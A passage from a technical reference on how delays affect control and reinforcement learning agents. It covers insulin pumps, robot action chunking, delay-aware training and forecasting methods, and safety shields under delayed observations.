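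None of these aircraft had a learned controller, but a reinforcement learning agent with saturated motors would face the same difficulty. The usual theory does not fit this case, because it treats the delay Δ as a fixed property of the system, while a speed limit on the motors makes the delay depend on the agent's actions. The agent's record of pending actions would also be misleading, because it lists the commanded positions rather than the ones the motors have reached.

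### Insulin that acts for hours

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. In a closed-loop system, a controller reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the pump. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags blood glucose by roughly 5 to 15 minutes. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, a lag of 10 minutes makes the reading 20 mg/dL too high, so the true value could be 65 when the sensor reads 85. Doctors regard a value below 70 as low and one below 54 as serious, because glucose that low can lead to confusion, seizures or loss of consciousness.

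Insulin itself causes a much longer delay. Even rapid-acting insulin takes about an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for three to five hours. The controller therefore has to predict how much further the doses already given will lower the patient's glucose.

A simplified patient makes the danger of repeated doses clear. Suppose each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, spread evenly over four hours, and the patient does not eat. Glucose is at 220 and the target is 120, so the correct dose is 2 units. After an hour, glucose has fallen only to 195. A controller that ignores the insulin still at work calculates that the patient needs another 1.5 units:

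| Hours after first dose | Glucose with one dose | Glucose with a second dose after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 220 |
| 1 | 195 | 195 |
| 2 | 170 | 151 |
| 3 | 145 | 108 |
| 4 | 120 | 64 |
| 5 | 120 | 45 |

At the time of the second dose, three quarters of the first, or 1.5 units, had yet to act. That was exactly enough to bring glucose down to the target. The mistake becomes dangerous only about three hours later. A robot that has driven too far forward can reverse, but a pump can only stop delivering insulin. It can't remove any, so the patient has to eat sugar.

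Modern pumps avoid this error by keeping a count of active insulin, known as insulin on board, which serves the same purpose as a list of pending actions. The dose can still be wrong if the pump's model of the patient is inaccurate. Suppose exercise has made the patient more sensitive to insulin, so that each unit lowers glucose by 80 mg/dL instead of 50. A single dose of 2 units, calculated to lower glucose from 220 to 120 mg/dL, now lowers it to 60. After the first hour the reading is only 15 mg/dL below the forecast, which is easy to mistake for sensor noise, but by the fourth hour it is 60 mg/dL below.

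Researchers have trained reinforcement learning controllers for insulin dosing, mostly in the UVA/Padova simulator, which models 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) gave their agent a record of past glucose readings and insulin doses. In tests covering 2.1 million simulated hours, the virtual patients spent a total of 4,610 days with low blood glucose under a baseline algorithm and 6 days under the learned one. The median of a combined risk score for high and low glucose fell from 8.34 to 4.24.

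An agent that learns insulin dosing by trial and error has to give bad doses to discover that they are bad. In *Offline reinforcement learning for safer blood glucose control in people with type 1 diabetes*, Emerson, Guy and McConville (2023) therefore trained agents on previously recorded data. On the same 30 virtual patients, this raised the time spent in the healthy range from 61.6 per cent with the strongest baseline to 65.3 per cent, with no increase in episodes of low glucose.

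Both studies trained and tested their agents in the same simulator, so their results provide little evidence about patients whose bodies respond differently from its equations. There is much less evidence from real patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Guangyu Wang et al., 2023) reports a trial in which a learned system guided the insulin doses of 16 patients. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL). The trial had no comparison group, and a daily average can hide short periods of dangerously low glucose. People with type 2 diabetes usually still produce some insulin, which also makes them a less demanding test of delay than the simulated patients.

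### Robots that move while they compute

In robotics, the delay often comes from the policy itself. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. They can have billions of parameters, and most of them learn by imitating human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured the delay for π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that sends commands to two robot arms every 20 ms:

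| Source of delay | Stationary robot | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 97 ms | 97 ms |
| Network | 7 ms | 21 ms |
| Image resizing | 1 ms | 11 ms |
| Other | 3 ms | 10 ms |
| Total | 109 ms | 139 ms |

A new command is therefore five or six control steps out of date by the time the robot can execute it. The full observation delay is somewhat longer, because the measurement starts only when the computer receives the image. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) likewise excludes observation latency from its definition of inference delay.

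Engineers keep a slow model usable by having it produce a sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk. For π0.5, a chunk contains 50 actions, or one second of movement, and the robot usually executes 25 of them before it switches to the next chunk. In the simplest arrangement, the robot stops while the model computes. These pauses waste time and create stop-and-go movements that the training data do not contain.

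If the model computes the next chunk of actions while the robot is still moving, the robot no longer pauses between chunks, but the chunks may not fit together. Black and colleagues give an example in which the current chunk passes above an obstacle, while the new one, based on an image from seven steps ago, passes below it. Switching from one to the other causes a violent jerk. A common remedy, temporal ensembling, averages the overlapping chunks. This reduces the jerk, but the average of a path above the obstacle and a path below it can lead straight into the obstacle.

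Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. Suppose the computation will take six steps. The robot will execute the next six actions of the old chunk during that time, so the method fixes them as the beginning of the new chunk. The following 19 actions also overlap with the old chunk, but the robot can still change them. The method pulls them towards the old plan, with a weight that declines to zero. The last 25 actions are new. The model generates a chunk by refining random noise in five rounds, and a correction in each round pushes the result towards the fixed actions. Since the delay varies, the method fixes as many actions as the longest of the last ten delays requires.

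In this reference's terms, the fixed actions are pending actions, and together with the old image they form the model's augmented state. Real-time chunking does not explicitly estimate the present state, so the model has to infer how the pending actions will change the scene.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six tasks with real robots, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. They ran 480 trials with 0, 100 or 200 ms of added latency, which gave total delays of about 6, 11 and 16 steps. Real-time chunking completed tasks at the same rate at every delay, while the stop-and-go method steadily slowed as the delay grew. With the added latency, both versions of temporal ensembling made the arms oscillate so strongly that the robot's protective stop, a safety mechanism separate from the learned policy, halted them.

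The correction at each refinement round takes time, which increases the delay it is meant to handle. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, moved the correction into training. They trained the model to complete recorded movements from the first few actions, and varied the number of given actions at random to imitate different delays. Total latency fell from 135 to 108 ms. In simulation, the new version solved more tasks than the original at delays of two steps or more, and very slightly fewer at zero or one. On real robots that assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso, the two versions performed about equally well.

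The trained version uses only the actions the robot can no longer change. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores a weaker influence from the planned actions that follow them. These methods smooth the transition between chunks, but the model's input is still an old image.

Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FutureRTC*, measured how much the old image matters. They tested π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated object-handling tasks, at delays of 5 to 20 control steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

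| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, treated as current | 46.9 | 11.7 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Old data, outdated actions skipped | 89.5 | 82.7 | 76.3 | 68.3 |
| Real-time chunking | 89.9 | 83.2 | 77.5 | 73.7 |
| FutureRTC | 94.2 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| True present image and robot position | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.6 |

In the first row, the robot executes each new chunk from its first action, as if no time had passed since the image was taken. Skipping the actions whose time has passed recovers most of the loss at short delays, and real-time chunking adds little in this test until the delay is long. In the last row, the model receives the true present image, which is impossible on a real robot because that image is not available when the computation starts. The delay does no harm in this ideal case, so the whole loss comes from outdated information.

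π0.5 relied almost entirely on the image. With the true current image and an old record of the robot's own position, it still completed 95.8 per cent of tasks at 20 steps. With an old image and the current position, it did no better than when both were old. SmolVLA, a smaller model, needed both inputs to be current. At 20 steps, it completed 77.6 per cent of tasks with both current, but only 16.4 per cent with a current image and an old position.

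FutureRTC predicts both quantities and leaves the original policy unchanged. It first adds up the pending movements to estimate the robot's position. Motors do not follow commands exactly, so this sum drifts from the true position, and a small neural network estimates the difference. A second network predicts the present image in the compressed form that the policy uses internally. It shifts the parts of the old image that the robot's movement will have displaced, then fills in what the movement has changed or uncovered. This is a form of direct forecasting. FutureRTC adds 3.6 ms to a 99 ms computation.

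The remaining error still grows with the delay, most clearly in long tasks. On LIBERO's longest tasks, increasing the delay from 5 to 20 steps reduced FutureRTC's success rate from 91.8 to 80.2 per cent and real-time chunking's from 87.0 to 58.0 per cent. A longer task contains more chunks, and a bad transition at any of them can make the task fail.

Jiang and colleagues also tested their method on a real two-armed robot, with a total delay of about 170 ms from the model, the network and data processing. It had the highest success rate in all three tasks, both at that delay and with another 150 ms added, but each task had only 20 trials. They also ran the comparisons themselves and had to rebuild most of the rival methods that require training.

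Overlapping computation with movement does not make a robot react faster. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a study of agents that play video games, an agent whose computation takes time L must plan at least 2L ahead. This is because the queue of actions must last at least L when the computation starts, and the new chunk of actions must last at least L until the next one arrives. A longer queue protects against slower computation, but it delays the first action that can respond to something new. Wen and colleagues found a related problem in simulated robots. When communication was disturbed, robots that had to finish each chunk before accepting a new plan achieved 27 per cent of their normal return, no better than robots that were sent single actions.

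In Black and colleagues' robot tests, a computation started every 25 steps and took about 6 steps, so the arms could take up to 31 steps, or 0.62 seconds, to respond to an unexpected event. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 31 cm in that time. The extra 200 ms raises the maximum response time to 0.82 seconds. FutureRTC can't remove this lag because its forecast relies on the robot causing most of the changes in the scene, and Jiang and colleagues warn that it may struggle when other agents move independently. If a person reaches into the workspace just after the camera captures an image, neither that image nor the pending actions contain any information about the person's hand.

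## How agents are trained to cope with delay, and what error remains

π0.5 learned by imitation, and engineers dealt with the delay afterwards. A reinforcement learning agent can instead train with the delay in place, so that its policy adapts to late observations. How well this works depends on what the agent receives as input and on how its training matches rewards to states.

### Agents that ignore the delay

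Standard algorithms learn from stored transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. With an observation delay of Δ steps, an unmodified agent stores

$$(s_{t-\Delta},\; a_t,\; r_t,\; s_{t-\Delta+1})$$

But the reward $r_t$ came from taking action $a_t$ in the hidden state $s_t$. Suppose the robot on its track has a delay of three steps, its wheels never slip, and its last observation puts it in cell 5. If it is actually in cell 8 and drives forward, it falls and loses 100 points, and the agent attributes the fall to driving forward from cell 5. If it is in cell 6, the same command is harmless. If one in ten forward commands recorded for cell 5 ends in a fall, the agent learns a value of −10, which is too high for cell 8 and too low for cell 6.

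The average also changes with the agent's behaviour. A more cautious agent issues fewer forward commands, so it is less often in cell 8 when it observes cell 5. Driving forward then starts to look safe again, although the track has not changed.

*Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* measured how much delay reduces agents' performance on DelayBench. The researchers evaluated each agent over 20 episodes, fitted a decreasing curve to its returns as a function of delay, and scored the agent by the area under the curve up to a delay of 16 steps. An agent that performed perfectly up to a delay of four steps and no better than chance beyond that would score 0.25.

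Without delay, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) achieved a much higher return than PPO on the legged robots, for example 5,283 against 1,942 on HalfCheetah. But SAC's return had dropped sharply by a delay of four steps, and PPO scored higher on six of the eight tasks over the full range of delays. The researchers note that the usual explanation for PPO's robustness is its clipping, which limits how much one update can change the policy. PPO still scored only between 0.10 and 0.14 on the three legged robots, so it is robust only in comparison with SAC.

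The mismatch in the stored transitions is easy to repair after the fact, because the true state $s_t$ arrives Δ steps later. SAC consists of an actor, which chooses the actions, and critics, which estimate the return that each action will bring. Hindsight critics receive the true state as well as the old observation, while the actor still receives only the old observation. Leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions, training adjusts the actor π to maximise

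$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s_{t-\Delta},\, s_t,\, a)\,\big] \quad \text{with } a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_{t-\Delta})$$

where Q is the critics' estimate. The critics are needed only during training, so the agent runs exactly as before once it is deployed. On the track, they learn that driving forward is fatal from cell 8 and harmless from cell 6. The actor, however, still can't tell these two cases apart.

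The researchers also added the pending actions to the agent's input, with and without hindsight critics:

| Task | PPO | SAC | SAC with hindsight critics | SAC with pending actions | SAC with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reacher | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
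| HalfCheetah | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Hopper | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Walker2d | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Swimmer | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Hindsight critics helped a great deal on Pendulum and HalfCheetah but hardly at all on tasks where the robot has to balance. With a delay of 16 steps, they too failed to produce satisfactory behaviour. Giving agents the pending actions made little difference on the balancing tasks either. This is surprising because the old state and the pending actions together determine the present state in a deterministic simulator, so the agents had the information they needed but did not learn to use it.

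### Adding the pending actions to the input

A policy that takes the augmented state as input needs no explicit forecast, so it has no chain of predictions in which errors could compound. The difficulty is that the input grows with the delay. In the version of Cheetah that Li and colleagues used, 18 numbers describe the robot's state and 6 describe each action, so a delay of 8 steps adds 48 numbers to the input and a delay of 128 steps adds 768.

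*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* compared several ways of handling this. The table gives the average return over a whole training run of one million steps, so it reflects the speed of learning as well as the final result:

| Method | HalfCheetah, 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Inverted pendulum, 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
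| SAC with recursive forecasting | 1,753 | 555 | 553 | 926 | 714 | 68 |
| SAC with the augmented state | 2,131 | 946 | 111 | 936 | 932 | 341 |
| BPQL | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 | 946 | 920 | 568 |
| D²HPG | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 | 950 | 937 | 637 |

Without delay, SAC earned 8,608 points on HalfCheetah and 964 on the inverted pendulum.

The augmented state works well on the inverted pendulum in this study with delays of up to ten steps, but the same combination scored only 0.02 on DelayBench. The two studies used different versions of the task and may have trained for different lengths of time, so the DelayBench score does not show that the augmented state performs poorly in general.

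BPQL keeps the augmented state for the actor but trains the critic on the true states once they have arrived. The critic's input therefore stays the same size however long the delay is, and only the actor has to process the long list of actions. This is similar to using a hindsight critic, except that the actor also receives its pending actions as input.

D²HPG comes from delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning, which is based on the fact that many augmented states are equivalent. Suppose each action adds its value to the robot's position, plus some random noise. A robot last observed at −0.2 with a pending action of 0.3 and one last observed at 0.0 with a pending action of 0.1 are both expected to be at 0.1, with the same uncertainty. The two augmented states give the same belief, so they can be merged under the theory.

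In a deterministic environment, this merging loses nothing. Each belief is then a single state, so there can't be more merged states than ordinary ones. With five actions and a delay of ten steps, there are nearly ten million times as many augmented states as ordinary ones, and merging removes that factor. The theoretical reduction in training data is much smaller, because the paper's bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of states and actions. With 1,000 ordinary states, the bound falls by a factor of about three.

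When chance is involved, merging augmented states with equal beliefs can discard useful information. In Liotet's example, two routes lead to the same belief, but the agent learns the true state sooner on one than on the other. For such cases, the paper merges augmented states whose beliefs are nearly equal and bounds the resulting loss.

The version used in the experiments, D²HPG, reconstructs undelayed transitions from old data instead of searching for equivalent states. It trains an undelayed policy on these transitions and trains the delayed policy to match the mean and spread of the undelayed policy's actions. BPQL provides the rest of the delayed policy's training. The delayed policy still receives every pending action, so its input grows with the delay.

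With a delay of 20 steps, D²HPG had the highest return on all six tasks. At 5 and 10 steps, VDPO, which also learns from an undelayed policy, had higher returns on Ant and Walker2d. At 20 steps, D²HPG's return ranged from 35 per cent (Walker2d) to 82 per cent (Ant) of SAC's return without delay. These simulated robots move deterministically, so a perfect forecast would have avoided the loss. The loss therefore comes from imperfect learning, and better training could in principle eliminate it.

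The researchers also added random noise to the motors at a delay of ten steps. When the noise was 5 per cent of the maximum action, D²HPG kept at least 90 per cent of its noise-free return on the five robots tested. At 10 per cent, it lost between 16 and 35 per cent, and BPQL lost between 11 and 31 per cent. The test had no undelayed agent for comparison, so it can't show how much of this loss the delay caused.

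### Forecasting one step at a time

Recursive forecasting gives the policy an estimate of the present state instead of a list of actions, so the input stays small. DATS does this with a one-step model that predicts a normal distribution over the next state. D-Dreamer uses a world model that compresses each observation into an internal state and rolls that state forward with a recurrent network, which makes it suitable for camera images.

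The earlier results for DATS and D-Dreamer came from running and walking robots. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* also tested both methods on two simulated robot arms, at a delay of 32 steps. On the scale where 1 is SAC without delay, DATS scored 0.92 on Pusher and 0.82 on Reacher, and D-Dreamer scored 0.87 and 0.84. On Walker2d at the same delay, DATS scored 0.02 and D-Dreamer 0.08. This is probably because a small error in an arm's estimated position stays small, while a walking robot that misjudges its balance falls over. The inverted pendulum in the table above fits this explanation. Its return with recursive forecasting fell from 926 at a delay of 5 steps to 68 at 20.

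Recursive forecasting also takes longer at longer delays. On HalfCheetah, DATS's computing time rose from 1.1 ms at a delay of 8 steps to 15 ms at 128 steps, and D-Dreamer's rose from 1.9 ms to 26.5 ms. This time adds to the delay that the forecast is supposed to compensate for.

### Forecasting the whole delay window at once

The Directly Forecasting Belief Transformer (DFBT) predicts the present state without using its own predictions as inputs. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, called tokens, and learns how much each one should influence each output. DFBT receives one token for each step of the delay window:

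$$(s_{t-\Delta},\; a_{t-\Delta+i},\; r_{t-\Delta+i}) \quad \text{for } i = 0, \dots, \Delta-1$$

Every token contains the last observed state, together with one pending action and the reward for that step. The outputs are predictions of all Δ unobserved states, from $s_{t-\Delta+1}$ to the present state $s_t$. The loss is the sum of their negative log-likelihoods:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{\Delta} \log b_\theta^{(i)}(s_{t-\Delta+i} \mid x_t)$$

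Here $b_\theta^{(i)}$ is the predicted distribution for the i-th step of the window. In deterministic environments, the researchers use the squared error instead. They train the network on recorded trajectories from D4RL, a public collection that includes random, mediocre and expert behaviour, and then freeze the network's weights.

The tokens include rewards from the delay window, which the agent would not yet have under the usual definition of observation delay. This is a problem for the comparison with other methods, because these rewards can reveal something about the current state. In a task that rewards speed, for instance, the latest reward indicates how fast the robot is moving now.

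After the forecaster has learned, a SAC agent trains in the delayed environment and treats the predicted state as the current one. The critic learns from true states and from several rewards at a time. Its target, again without the bonus for varied actions, is

$$Y = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\, r_{t-\Delta+i} + \gamma^N\, Q(s_{t-\Delta+N},\, a) \quad \text{with } a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s_{t-\Delta+N})$$

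The critic receives the true state, but the actor chooses its action from the predicted state $\hat s$, so it learns to allow for the forecaster's errors. With N set to 8, the actor trains on forecasts 8 steps ahead, according to the published equations. When the delay is 128 steps, it has to act on forecasts 128 steps ahead, whose errors may be larger than those in training.

The table compares DFBT with the best rival of each type, on the scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is SAC without delay:

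| Robot | Delay | DFBT | Best augmented-state method | Best other forecasting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| HalfCheetah | 128 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Hopper | 8 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Hopper | 32 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Hopper | 128 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Walker2d | 8 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| Walker2d | 32 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
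| Walker2d | 128 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

DFBT beats the other forecasting methods in every test, usually by a wide margin. Augmented-state methods do better than DFBT on all three robots at a delay of 8 steps, and on Hopper at 32. However, each result comes from only five training runs, and some of these differences are within the normal spread between runs. At 128 steps DFBT leads on every robot, but on Hopper it retains only a fifth of its undelayed performance. Most of that loss occurs between delays of 32 and 64 steps, where its score falls from 0.68 to 0.19.

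On HalfCheetah, by contrast, DFBT loses about 60 per cent of the undelayed performance at every delay from 8 to 128 steps, so a growing forecast error can't be the main cause. On the other two robots, part of the loss comes from freezing the forecaster. Continuing to train it alongside the policy at a delay of 32 steps raised the score from 0.68 to 0.84 on Hopper and from 0.64 to 0.96 on Walker2d. As the policy learns, it moves the robot through states that the recorded data may not contain, and further training lets the forecaster adjust to them. The recorded data are still necessary, because a forecaster trained only alongside the policy led to scores of about 0.1.

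### Whether direct forecasting removes compounding

According to the DFBT paper, direct forecasting addresses compounding errors effectively, and its prediction error hardly depends on the delay. Direct forecasting certainly avoids using each prediction as the input to the next. A calculation with the single-number system shows how much this helps.

Suppose x starts at 1, the agent does nothing, and x grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. A recursive model learns this factor 1 per cent too high, as 1.212. A direct model learns the total growth over the whole delay, also 1 per cent too high:

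| Delay | True state | Recursive forecast | Direct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 6.19 | 6.84 | 6.25 |
| 20 steps | 38.3 | 46.8 | 38.7 |

The direct forecast is about 10 times as accurate after 10 steps and about 22 times as accurate after 20. Its error still rises from 0.06 to 0.38, because it is a fixed percentage of a growing quantity. A perfect direct model would make the same errors if the last observation were 1 per cent too high, since the system amplifies the difference. Random disturbances during the delay window also still cause error. The example favours direct forecasting by assuming that growth over 20 steps is as easy to learn as growth over one.

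The theory behind DFBT makes a similar assumption. Its bound on the lost return replaces the compounding term with a single number, $\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}$, which does not contain Δ. But the paper defines this number as the largest error among all the predictions in the window. As the window grows, it includes harder predictions, so $\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}$ can grow too. The guarantee is better than the one for recursive forecasting only if

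$$\varepsilon_{\text{direct}} \le \varepsilon\,\frac{1 - L^\Delta}{1 - L}$$

With a one-step error of 0.01 and a delay of 32 steps, the limit on the right is 2.0 for a Lipschitz constant of 1.1 and 0.097 for a constant of 0.9. A direct model can therefore easily have the better guarantee in a strongly unstable system, but it must be very accurate to have it in a stable one. The researchers support the condition with experiments but do not determine how much data a direct model needs to meet it.

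Li and colleagues are more cautious about what direct prediction achieves. In their account it relocates the difficulty from the time of use to the time of training, because the effect of a long action sequence is harder to learn than the effect of one action. Their model, DPWM, compresses the whole sequence into a single vector and predicts only the final state. They trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps and compared it with MoSim, the recursive physics-based model, on data from a skilled policy mixed with random stretches. The table gives the mean squared error:

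| Steps ahead | Cheetah, direct | Cheetah, recursive | Humanoid, direct | Humanoid, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 11.0 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| 200 | 1.4 | failed | 7.8 | 20.4 |

How much direct prediction reduces the growth in error depends on the robot. On Cheetah, it almost eliminates the growth over the first 100 steps. On Humanoid, its error at 100 steps is about a third of the recursive model's, but that error has grown 21-fold since the first step, compared with 25-fold for the recursive model.

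Li and colleagues also found that the training target matters more than the absence of recursion. ADM processes actions one after another, and its developers trained it to predict at most three steps ahead. When Li and colleagues retrained it on sequences of up to 100 steps, its normalised error on Humanoid at 100 steps fell from 0.78 to 0.30, compared with 0.27 for DPWM. However, its error at one step rose from 0.14 to 0.34. This agrees with Singh's finding that training over several steps can stop a recursive model's errors from growing. Some of DFBT's advantage may likewise come from training on the whole delay window.

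A one-step loss gives every transition the same weight, although in an unstable system the earliest errors grow the most. Training on the final state automatically weights errors by how much they grow.

A forecaster's accuracy also depends on the kind of actions in its training data. On Humanoid, DPWM's error at 100 steps was 0.27 for actions like those in its training data and 0.61 for random actions. Li and colleagues measured only prediction error, so their results do not show how well an agent would act on these forecasts.

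### Delays that vary

Most of these methods assume a fixed delay. An agent that receives only the old observation has to learn to anticipate a fixed number of steps ahead, and *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* warns that such a policy is brittle when the delay varies. Methods that use the augmented state can also perform worse under varying delays. In the DFBT experiments, BPQL scored 0.87 on Hopper with a fixed delay of 8 steps but only 0.20 when the delay varied between 1 and 8, even though the observations were then more recent on average. DFBT scored 0.77 with the fixed delay and 0.86 with the varying delay.

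Treating every delay as the longest one makes the delay constant. Lee and colleagues combined this approach with BPQL and tested it with delays drawn uniformly from 1 to a maximum of 5, 10 or 20 steps. The combination earned nearly the same returns as ordinary BPQL with a fixed delay at the maximum, and higher returns than the other methods on every task.

An agent that treats every delay as the longest ignores newer observations that have already arrived. If delays are independent and equally likely to be any whole number of steps from 1 to 20, the newest observation available is on average about 5 steps old, but this agent uses one that is 20 steps old. In the single-number system, the unavoidable error from random disturbances has a standard deviation of 3.4σ after 5 steps and 58σ after 20. The difference would be much smaller in a stable system.

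If each observation contains the full state, an agent can use the newest one and ignore older ones that arrive after it. A single camera image does not show, for example, how fast an object is moving, so an older image can still add information when it arrives after a newer one.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* handles such late arrivals with a world model that has two ways of moving its internal state z forward. If the observation $o_k$ for a time step has arrived, the model uses it. Otherwise, it predicts from the previous state and action alone:

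$$z_k \sim \begin{cases} q(z_k \mid z_{k-1}, a_{k-1}, o_k) & \text{if } o_k \text{ has arrived} \\ p(z_k \mid z_{k-1}, a_{k-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that at step 10 the observations from steps 7, 9 and 10 are still missing, and that the one from step 7 arrives at step 11. The agent returns to the belief it stored for step 6 and recalculates everything after it:

| Calculation made at | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Step 9 | Step 10 | Step 11 |
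|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | observed | predicted | observed | predicted | predicted | |
| Step 11 | stored | observed | observed | predicted | predicted | predicted |

The agent has to go back because its latest belief may have lost information. Suppose each press of a switch toggles a lamp between on and off, and each observation shows only whether there was a press. If one observation is missing, the agent's belief is 50 per cent "on" and 50 per cent "off". When the missing observation arrives, the agent can't work out the lamp's state from that belief, but it can from the stored sequence. The buffer never needs to hold more observations than the maximum delay.

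The method is still a form of recursive forecasting, so errors can compound across the steps without observations. Each observation that arrives, even out of order, corrects the chain of predictions. The world model trains on complete episodes after all observations have arrived. The policy trains on beliefs based only on the observations the agent had at the time, so it learns to act under the uncertainty it will face later.

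The agent needs timestamps to work out how old each observation is and therefore how far ahead to predict. Execution delays are harder to handle, because the agent can't know how late a command will be until after sending it. Wen and colleagues tested time-labelled action sequences, which avoid this problem by leaving the timing to the motor.

### Delays longer than those in training

A policy that uses the augmented state takes a fixed number of pending actions as input. Suppose the robot on the track trained with a delay of three steps, but the delay rises to five. Its last observation puts it in cell 3, and all five pending actions are "forward", so it is actually in cell 8. The input holds only three of those actions, so the policy responds as if the robot were in cell 6 with two safe moves left, and the next forward command sends the robot over the edge.

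If the agent knows the new delay, a recursive model can predict two more steps, though its error keeps growing. A direct model has to extrapolate beyond its training. In tests by Li and colleagues, models trained on sequences of up to 50 steps quickly became inaccurate beyond that length. When models trained on up to 100 steps predicted 200 steps ahead instead of 100, their squared error grew by a factor of 1.3 on Humanoid, 3 on Cheetah, 5 on Walker and 10 on Hopper. Training on up to 400 steps gave larger errors at very short horizons.

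Training with a wide range of delays offers some protection. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* reports that agents trained this way did much better when delays in use were shorter than in training, and lost very little when they were longer. These results measure return and do not show whether the agents acted safely.

Treating every delay as the longest works only if the assumed maximum is correct. If the assumed maximum is 20 steps and an observation takes 25, the agent lacks the state it needs when it has to act. Raising the maximum to 25 would cover this case, but the agent would then always use older observations. In the single-number system, the standard deviation of the unavoidable error would rise from 58σ to 144σ, even if a delay of 25 steps almost never occurred.

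## How safety can be kept when the prediction is wrong

Better training makes an agent's predictions more accurate, but some error remains, so engineers often put a safety filter between the agent and the motors. The filter checks each proposed action against a model of the system and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. When observations are delayed, however, the filter doesn't know the present state any more than the agent does.

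### Why a filter fails on old observations

A filter permits only actions that lead to states from which the system can still avoid every unsafe state. If the system starts in such a state, it never reaches an unsafe one. This guarantee holds only if the filter checks each action in the state where the action takes effect.

On the robot's track, a filter with no observation delay blocks the forward command only in cell 8. With a delay of three steps, the filter's latest observation may still be cell 5 when the robot is in cell 8. It then applies the correct rule to the wrong cell and permits the command, and the robot falls.

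Molnár, Singletary and colleagues (2020) describe an extreme case in *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays*. They treat an epidemic as a system to control, with social distancing as the action and a limit on the number of infected people as the safety specification. They estimated from US COVID-19 data that case numbers lagged infections by 11 days. In mid-March 2020, the number of infected people rose from a few thousand to more than a hundred thousand within 11 days. Under the limit of 200,000 that they used in a simulation, a filter given the delayed data would have used a count of a few thousand when the actual number was already more than half the limit.

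### Shields that allow for the delay

A shield is a safety filter that an algorithm computes in advance from a finite model of the system and a safety specification. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* extends shielding to delayed observations, and Cano Córdoba gives the full algorithm in his thesis.

The algorithm first solves a safety game in which observations arrive without delay. In this game, the environment may always make the worst possible move, and the agent loses if it reaches an unsafe state. The algorithm removes every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. A state with no actions left counts as lost, so the algorithm also removes the actions that could lead there, repeating this until nothing changes. The remaining actions form the most permissive safe strategy, $\rho_0$.

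The algorithm then adds the delay one step at a time. With a delay of d steps, the shield knows the last observed state s and the pending actions $a_1, \dots, a_d$, starting with the oldest. It permits

$$\rho_d(s, a_1, \dots, a_d) = \bigcap_{s' \in N(s, a_1)} \rho_{d-1}(s', a_2, \dots, a_d)$$

where $N(s, a_1)$ is the set of states that can follow s after action $a_1$. One of these states will be the next observation, and from there only d − 1 actions are pending. The shield doesn't know which one it will be, so it permits only the actions that are safe in all of them.

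Suppose the environment decides whether the robot's wheels grip or slip on the track. With a delay of one step, a last observation of cell 7 and "forward" as the pending action, the robot is now in cell 8 if the wheels gripped and in cell 7 if they slipped. Driving forward is safe from cell 7 but not from cell 8, so the shield blocks it and permits standing still or reversing. With a delay of three steps and a last observation of cell 5, the shield permits "forward" if no more than two of the three pending actions are "forward". A shield that did not store the pending actions would have to block "forward" every time in this case.

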